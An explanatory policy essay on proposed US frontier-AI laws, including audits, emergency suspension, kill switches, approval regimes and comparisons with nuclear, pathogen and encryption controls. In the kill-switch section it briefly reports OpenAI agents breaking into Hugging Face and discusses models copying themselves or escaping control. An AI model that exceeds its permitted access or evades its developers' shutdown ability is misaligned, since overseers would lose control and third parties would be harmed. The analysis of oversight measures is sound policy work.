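Large developers would also need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or run a frontier model. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it, so filing one is not the same as getting a licence.

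### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the laws in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits too, to check whether a company had substantially followed its own framework. The auditor and the company could not own stakes in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. These audits can catch a company that breaks its promises, but not one that promises very little. The bill partly deals with this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company that made a significant change to its framework would also have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons would presumably have counted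 as a significant change.

The largest developers would face a second check, by a private "independent verification organization" that the department licenses. It would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the verifier values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes. An equally dangerous model with $5 billion in annual benefits fails. The test therefore allows more danger from a more popular product, even though many people at risk may never use it.

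The verifier would report at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about any recommendations, but the bill doesn't explicitly require it to follow them. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may attract firms to a new and risky business, but it leaves fear of losing their licence as their main reason to be careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the government must do the checking itself at first, because there is no independent private market for it yet. The group would let approved private firms take over gradually, but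 the government would keep the power to act when they fail.

### Going to court first

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill before Congress.

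Four months earlier, the government had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with an order that no judge had seen, which helps explain why the company wants a court involved. A judge would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. Going to court need not cause a long delay, because American courts can issue temporary orders within a day in an emergency. Evidence is a greater difficulty, because the developer has the model, the test results and the records of how people use it, and the government would have to prove its case with whatever it could obtain.

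### Emergency suspension

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time.
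2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer whom the Secretary chooses, must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
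4. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Courts could not review the order for up to 45 days, except on constitutional claims. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar one might end before the company got a ruling from the department, let alone a court. The bill would still have improved Anthropic's position by requiring the Secretary to describe the risk, state the conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. In June, Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing the controls.

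The Secretary could also stop short of a complete shutdown by restricting certain users or suspending the model until the company adds a particular safeguard. The order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Covering those later models is a sensible answer to distillation, but officials would still have to find the copies, and a foreign developer could ignore the order. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years.

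The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another recall like June's. Lutnick's letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary who gave the same reason could argue that the rule did not apply.

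### Shutdown orders

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that this was days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents and maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies that refused would face daily fines.

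The power applies in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, that could include misuse, such as a gang using a model to rob a bank, because the developer did not intend that either. A court might reject this reading because it doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". If the court accepted it, the department could shut down a product used by millions of people because a few of them used it to commit crimes.

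A kill switch also works only on computers that the developer controls, so it cannot stop a downloaded copy of an open-weight model or a model that has copied itself elsewhere. It helps only if the developer notices that something is wrong. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the OpenAI incident by seeking to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could prevent some escapes rather than only limit the damage, as a kill switch does.

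The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. The FRONTIER Act would invalidate other federal powers to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless they expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. The Department of Homeland Security might then be legally barred from using its kill switch in the worst cases.

### Blocking or approving a release

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a power that the government could use before a model's release. An emergency power, by contrast, is designed for a danger that is already present or imminent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the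 aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, would have written the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI and instead relies on private verifiers under a new Under Secretary.

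If officials only have the power to block a model, a developer can go ahead unless they act, so an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through. An approval system makes developers wait until officials act, so understaffing would hold up safe models.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how a regulator could require approval before training, before a developer publishes the weights and before it offers hosted access. They draw on the Food and Drug Administration, which follows a drug from early research until after it goes on sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. In their view, frontier models should be released only when the government can assure the public that they are aligned and safe. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill are the closest equivalent in Congress to this kind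 of approval.

### Who has to prove what?

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act require the government to show that a model is dangerous, while an approval system requires the developer to show that it is safe. If the evidence is weak, a model could therefore be allowed under either proposal but blocked under an approval system.

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and everyone agrees that a model is too dangerous to release if it at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a crucial step in making a virus. In a trial, 6 of 40 novices complete the step with the model and 3 of 40 complete it without. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 7.5, so the model might halve a novice's chances or make them seven times as good.

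Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to convince a court that the danger is real and imminent. It would probably fail with this evidence, so the company could sell Borderline. Under Mark and Scher's approval system, the company has to show that the model is safe, but it would also fail, and the model would stay off the market. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two because it does not define "adequate evidence". The Secretary might be able to suspend Borderline for 45 days on a result like this, but would find it harder to justify a final order.

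A bigger trial might settle the question. If 15 of 200 novices succeeded in each group, the upper end of the interval would fall just below 2, and the company could rule out a doubling. But that would take 400 people, more than twice as many as the 2025 laboratory trial, which was already too slow to guide a model's release. An approval system that required this evidence would delay harmless models for months, and one that allowed release until a model was proven dangerous would leave a dangerous model available for at least that long.

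The developer is usually in a better position to run such a trial, but has little reason to do so if uncertainty works in its favour. This is a good argument for making developers bear at least part of the burden of proof. It is strongest for open weights, because their release can't be undone, while a regulator that wrongly allows hosted access can later withdraw permission.

### What Congress might pass

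*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress that week, and President Trump still opposed regulation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

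Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Congress must also decide what happens to the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those states might argue that the word "new" spares their existing laws, but the summary would weaken that argument. California's protections for whistleblowers would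 probably remain, because they fall outside these three areas.

The Great American AI Act would have overridden more state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall for this reason. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework and even longer before their first assessment by a licensed verifier. If the ban covers existing laws, developers might for a time have fewer duties than they have now.

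### Legal limits on approval

Mark and Scher conclude that American courts would probably accept an approval system, but only if Congress created it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency cannot decide matters of vast economic or political importance without clear authority from Congress.

Slow rulemaking is expected to be the main obstacle. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules this way. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so a rule written with one model in mind could easily take effect after its successor is released. An emergency order avoids this problem because the Commerce Secretary can issue it without waiting for a rule.

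The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may also limit what a regulator can do. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, but not the weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption software. A district court treated the software as speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine and communicates nothing to a reader. The decision does not bind other courts, so the question remains open.

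If they are right, the government could stop a company from publishing a model's weights more easily than it could stop a scientist from publishing a better way to train one. That would work fairly well against misuse, since an attacker can use weights immediately. It would do much less to protect a compute cap, which fails as training methods improve.

If a court decided that releasing a model is speech, the burden of proof would matter again. A rule that requires official permission before someone speaks is a "prior restraint". In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed such a system only if the censor acted quickly, went to court promptly and bore the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think an approval system could include enough procedural protection to be upheld. But a system that made developers prove safety and set no deadline for the regulator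 would be much more likely to be struck down.

### Restricting findings

Discoveries that make models more powerful can spread even when the models themselves require approval. Mark and Scher therefore also consider letting the government classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for sensitive nuclear research. Publishing a classified method would then be punishable.

Banning publication of research would be far harder to defend in court, because it is a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper that makes training 5% cheaper could hardly meet that test, even if many such papers together brought a dangerous system much closer.

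Scientists can also choose to keep their work secret. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper contained measurements suggesting that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy worked unusually well in this case because the withheld paper would have corrected their mistake.

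In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

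The NSA's request concerned knowledge, which is harder to contain than a model. The idea behind an attack may fit on a page, and someone who has read it no longer needs the model that found it. Vetting the model's users would then achieve little.

The NSA only made a request, so the companies could refuse. If the government ordered them not to publish, the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat would make the order harder to justify. Yet an unrepaired weakness in widely used encryption would be a stronger reason for secrecy than almost any other AI finding so far. Some of the harm would also be impossible to undo, because a spy who has recorded encrypted messages can read them years later if the encryption is broken.

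Pausing research is harder to justify than delaying publication. Defenders need to know which systems are weak, and the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so its interests are mixed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure without slowing research. She points out that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

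Much depends on how quickly people can replace the vulnerable systems. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but governments and banks may need years to change their encryption. The companies would have to keep their findings secret for most of that time, while other laboratories' models became able to make the same discoveries. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption that week but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

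## How well do comparisons with nuclear material, pathogens and encryption hold?

People who want strict limits on AI models often compare them with enriched uranium or deadly viruses. Opponents prefer to compare them with encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to contain in the 1990s. Tort lawyers compare AI models with blasting and similar activities, which the law allows while making the people who carry them out pay for any harm they cause.

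| Precedent | What the law controls | Where it draws the line | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Kilograms and enrichment | Advanced chips |
| Pathogens | Named organisms and toxins, and the people who handle them | An official list | Model weights and approved users |
| Encryption in the 1990s | Exports of software | Length of the key | Open-weight models and published research |
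| Abnormally dangerous activities | Nothing in advance, but whoever causes harm pays for it | A court's view of the risk | Training and releasing frontier models |

### Nuclear material and chips

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, can therefore measure the danger in kilograms. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". That is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium.

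Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they count and measure there, and use seals and surveillance to detect tampering between visits. How often they need to check depends on how fast a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimates are 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month, which could be too late if a state had the metal and everything else ready. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

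Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. But inspections depend on the host country's consent. North Korea expelled inspectors and later tested a bomb. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Iran refused to discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

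In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that chips resemble uranium because few companies can make them and because they largely determine what AI can do. To support the second point, they cite a correlation of over 95% between models' training compute and their benchmark scores.

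The plan would require sellers of high-end chips to hold a licence naming the buyer, and buyers to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, watch them through tamper-evident cameras and supervise the disposal of old chips. Unlike uranium, chips could also help with enforcement. A chip can estimate its position from signal delays to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and it could shut down if smuggled abroad.

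Hendrycks and his co-authors would also guard model weights, but mainly against terrorists and disloyal employees. They think keeping out the best foreign spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They rely instead on a form of deterrence between great powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made a reckless bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres.

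They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Iran fits that idea poorly, because the attacks came first and inspectors then lost access to the bombed sites. It is only one case, but it suggests that using force can end the monitoring needed to tell whether more force is necessary.

The comparison with uranium works fairly well for chips, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a stolen chip would show up as missing from the inventory. But the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb barely changes. If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed falls about 100-fold in five years. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the AI equivalent of a nuclear "significant quantity".

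The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for the finished model. Accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store will be 8 kg short, but it cannot reveal that a thief has copied a model's weights, because the originals are still there.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the techniques are well known and adversaries can catch up within months. This claim is too strong for the largest training runs, which still need tens of thousands of chips, but it fits hacking ability quite well, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed.

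#### What inspectors would learn

Inspection can also reveal secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of a scientific calculation.

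AI poses the same problem, because records detailed enough to prove what a data centre did may also show how a company trains its models. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, without capping their size. This would reduce the risk of surprise, but a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied. They call this speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspector.

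### Pathogens

The United States controls dangerous pathogens by name. Federal officials keep a list of several dozen organisms and toxins, called "select agents", which includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. They must review the list at least every two years. The rules exempt small amounts of some toxins and certain weakened strains. A laboratory has to register before it can hold anything on the list, and must keep records and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and some people, including those with serious criminal convictions, cannot get approval.

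Congress built this system in response to particular failures. In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail, and the next year Congress ordered controls on transfers. After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, Congress extended the rules to possession. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. If that is right, he already had authorised access, and an identity check would have shown nothing wrong. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must now keep assessing whether their staff are reliable.

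Pathogens are a better comparison for model weights than uranium is in one respect, because pathogens and weights can both be reproduced. An inspector learns very little by weighing a sample of bacteria when a thief can take a trace and grow more. The select agent rules therefore concentrate on who can enter a laboratory and who has handled each stored sample. An AI company can keep similar records of who has access to its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the same lesson from the vetting of people who work with weapons secrets. They warn that once someone publishes a "cookbook" for a biological weapon, anyone can use it indefinitely.

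The list of regulated pathogens is harder to copy for AI. Ebola virus is about as dangerous now as it was twenty years ago, so it can stay on a list for decades, while a list of AI models would be out of date within months. Registering users would also be far more intrusive for AI. Few people need to work with Ebola virus, so only a few hundred laboratories have to register, but a general-purpose model has customers in almost every profession.

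AI has one advantage over pathogens: a developer can host a model and let a school use it without handing over the weights. There is no safe way to give a school access to Ebola virus.

Control over stored samples has become less effective as making viruses has become easier. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The select agent rules cover genetic material that can produce certain listed viruses, but officials depend on DNA companies to notice a suspicious order. Distillation causes a similar problem for AI, because a rival can train its own model on another model's outputs without access to the original file.

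### Encryption

Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required an arms licence. Officials drew the line largely by key length and readily approved many products with 40-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers he had access to at work. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

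American export controls mostly failed to contain strong encryption. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. The US government investigated him under the Arms Export Control Act but closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the rules treated printed code more leniently than code on a disk. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption freely, and American companies complained that they were losing customers.

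Supporters of the controls also lost ground in court, but no final ruling forced the government to relax them. In *Bernstein*, an appeals panel ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it left open whether national security could still justify the export rules. The government had already moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most ordinary encryption products after a review.

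The weak encryption outlasted the policy that required it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites and browsers use the short keys of the 1990s, and then read the encrypted traffic. A compute threshold could also have effects that outlast it if developers built their products around it, though such thresholds usually add duties and don't require anyone to sell weaker security.

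AI is most like encryption when a developer publishes a model's weights or a scientist publishes a training method. With both technologies, the government is trying to stop people from copying information, and a foreign competitor can publish its own. Fixed numerical limits in regulations also went out of date in both fields as computers improved.

One programmer could write the encryption program PGP, and its code fitted in a book. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and its developer can sell access without handing over a copy. So the failure of encryption controls is much weaker evidence that the government could not control a hosted model.

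Encryption also differs from powerful AI in the harms it can cause. Strong encryption made it harder for police and spies to read messages, but it protected honest users directly and could not itself spread a disease or shut down a power grid. When the National Security Agency asked AI companies to pause some cryptography research in December 2026, it was worried about new ways to break encryption rather than stronger encryption.

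After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. This narrower rule, which restricts how information is used rather than the information itself, works if prosecutors can identify the person who intends to help, but it does little about a model that gives the same instructions to a stranger.

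### Strict liability

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Normally the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which is called negligence. For "abnormally dangerous" activities, American courts use strict liability instead. If a company's blasting cracks a neighbour's house, the company pays even if it took reasonable care.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving fails the second condition because almost everyone does it.

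Strict liability doesn't require a regulator to approve anything. Unlike negligence law, it also makes companies pay for accidents that care could not have prevented, which gives them a reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In US tort law, an activity generally qualifies if it poses a serious risk even when done with reasonable care and is not in common usage. Advanced AI meets the first condition if nobody knows how to make such a system reliably controllable. The second is more debatable and depends on which activity the court considers, since millions of people use AI but very few companies train frontier models.

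Compensation breaks down in a real catastrophe, because no company could pay for it and the victims might not be alive to sue. Weil's answer is to award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In simplified form:

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe) ÷ chance of a smaller accident

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, so the formula gives punitive damages of $1 billion. The company now expects to pay $110 million, which equals the full expected harm, even if it never pays for the catastrophe itself.

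This would be hard to apply, because a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 100,000. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $10 billion. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is already ten times the compensation. Weil would also require companies to carry insurance, to give insurers a reason to examine the risk before an accident.

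Strict liability fits loss of control better than misuse, because when a developer loses control of a model, the harm comes from the developer's own activity. Courts have been more reluctant to make a product's maker pay when a terrorist uses the product to kill people, and victims of an AI-assisted attack would also have to prove that the model made a difference.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

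In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these comparisons are flawed because the danger of a general-purpose model depends on how people use it, and the model often lacks the information to detect misuse. A phishing attack, for example, may involve searching social media, choosing targets, writing emails and using stolen passwords. None of these tasks has to look criminal by itself, because the attacker's own program combines them. Narayanan and Kapoor think building a model nobody can misuse is like building a computer nobody can misuse.

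This argument is persuasive for phishing. It is weaker for biological weapons, where a single request may be revealing, and for hosted models, whose developers can look for patterns across thousands of requests from the same account.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Like Toner, they expect falling training costs to make such policies harder to enforce over time, and they add that criminals would ignore the licences. They argue that even if the policies worked for a while, society would come to depend on a few models. A flaw in one of them could affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study safety.

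They would invest in resilience instead, which they define as the capacity to deal with harm. For phishing, that means better email filters and safer browsers. For biological weapons, it means controls on the materials and equipment, which work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also favour early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think liability suits AI better than judging risks in advance, but warn that causes are hard to prove and that lawsuits could discourage useful work.

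Most of these measures would help no matter how AI develops. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, more cautiously, promoting competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore disagree with supporters of nonproliferation partly about what AI will become, and no existing experiment can settle that.

They also make the moral argument that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think estimates of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to justify such restrictions. But a company that releases a risky model also imposes its beliefs on people who never agreed to the risk, so the principle does not show that doing nothing is neutral. It is still a good reason to prefer measures that most people can accept.

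By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote in their first tests. The change in emphasis is smaller than it may sound, since the 2025 essay already compared AI with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. They still think that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of change. They now describe a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

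### Who would hold the power?

The nuclear precedent also has a political drawback. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and its other members agree to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to work towards disarmament. A similar bargain over AI would give the favoured states more than military power, because the same models can also write software and do scientific research.

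Inside a country, the favoured members would probably be companies. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* makes this objection to Executive Order 14409. The order lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners" for early access, but it doesn't define the term or limit how long early access can last, so a model might in principle never reach the general public. The article argues that leading companies have good reason to accept this system because it could lock in their position, and that the White House would gain a way to reward its allies.

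Contrary to many safety advocates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the safest course is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Wide distribution would prevent a monopoly on access, but it would also give that ability to people who want to make a biological weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a monopoly, opposing an American project to build superintelligence and dominate the world, partly because China would probably try to stop it. They want several powers to have advanced AI while terrorists and small rogue states do not. This would avoid a single ruler but leave ordinary people and small companies dependent on whoever controls the chips and the models. Public criteria for access and a right of appeal would reduce that danger without requiring anyone to publish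 the weights.

### Can defences keep up?

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some defences take too long, for infrastructure as well as vaccines. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that a power company may be unable to stop its systems to install a software fix, and that some of its software may come from a company that no longer exists. If an attack burns out large transformers, replacing them can take years. Hendrycks and his co-authors would therefore share technologies that mainly help defenders, but restrict those that could cause a catastrophe and mainly help attackers.

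AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, that would not necessarily be reassuring. They concede in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. Defenders at a hospital, for example, do have to wait, so the obstacles that slow AI's benefits may slow defenders more than criminals.

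Some infrastructure operators are also adding new weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some experts are more optimistic and think testing and familiar security practices can largely control the risks from AI hacking. Both views may be right, because an organization such as a school can know which security flaws to fix but have nobody to fix them.

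Restricting a model and strengthening defences can work together. In a simple case:

period of exposure = time needed to build the defence − time by which controls delay the attacker

The figures below are invented, except that five months is roughly the head start that defenders got from the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

| Target and policy | Time to build the defence | Delay from controls | Period of exposure |
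|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2 months | 5 months | None |
| Power company | 36 months | 5 months | 31 months |
| Power company, stricter controls | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Power company, more money for defence | 18 months | 5 months | 13 months |
| Power company, both | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The existing delay is enough for the browser company. For the power company, more money for defence helps more than stricter controls, but the two together help most. If nobody knew how to make a vaccine for a virus, however, extra money might save little time, and delay would matter more.

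Funding for defence is also harder to arrange than restrictions on a few AI companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government has a poor record on this. A president can restrict a company with a letter, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Restrictions may therefore come first, and if they make the danger seem over, legislators may lose interest in funding defences.
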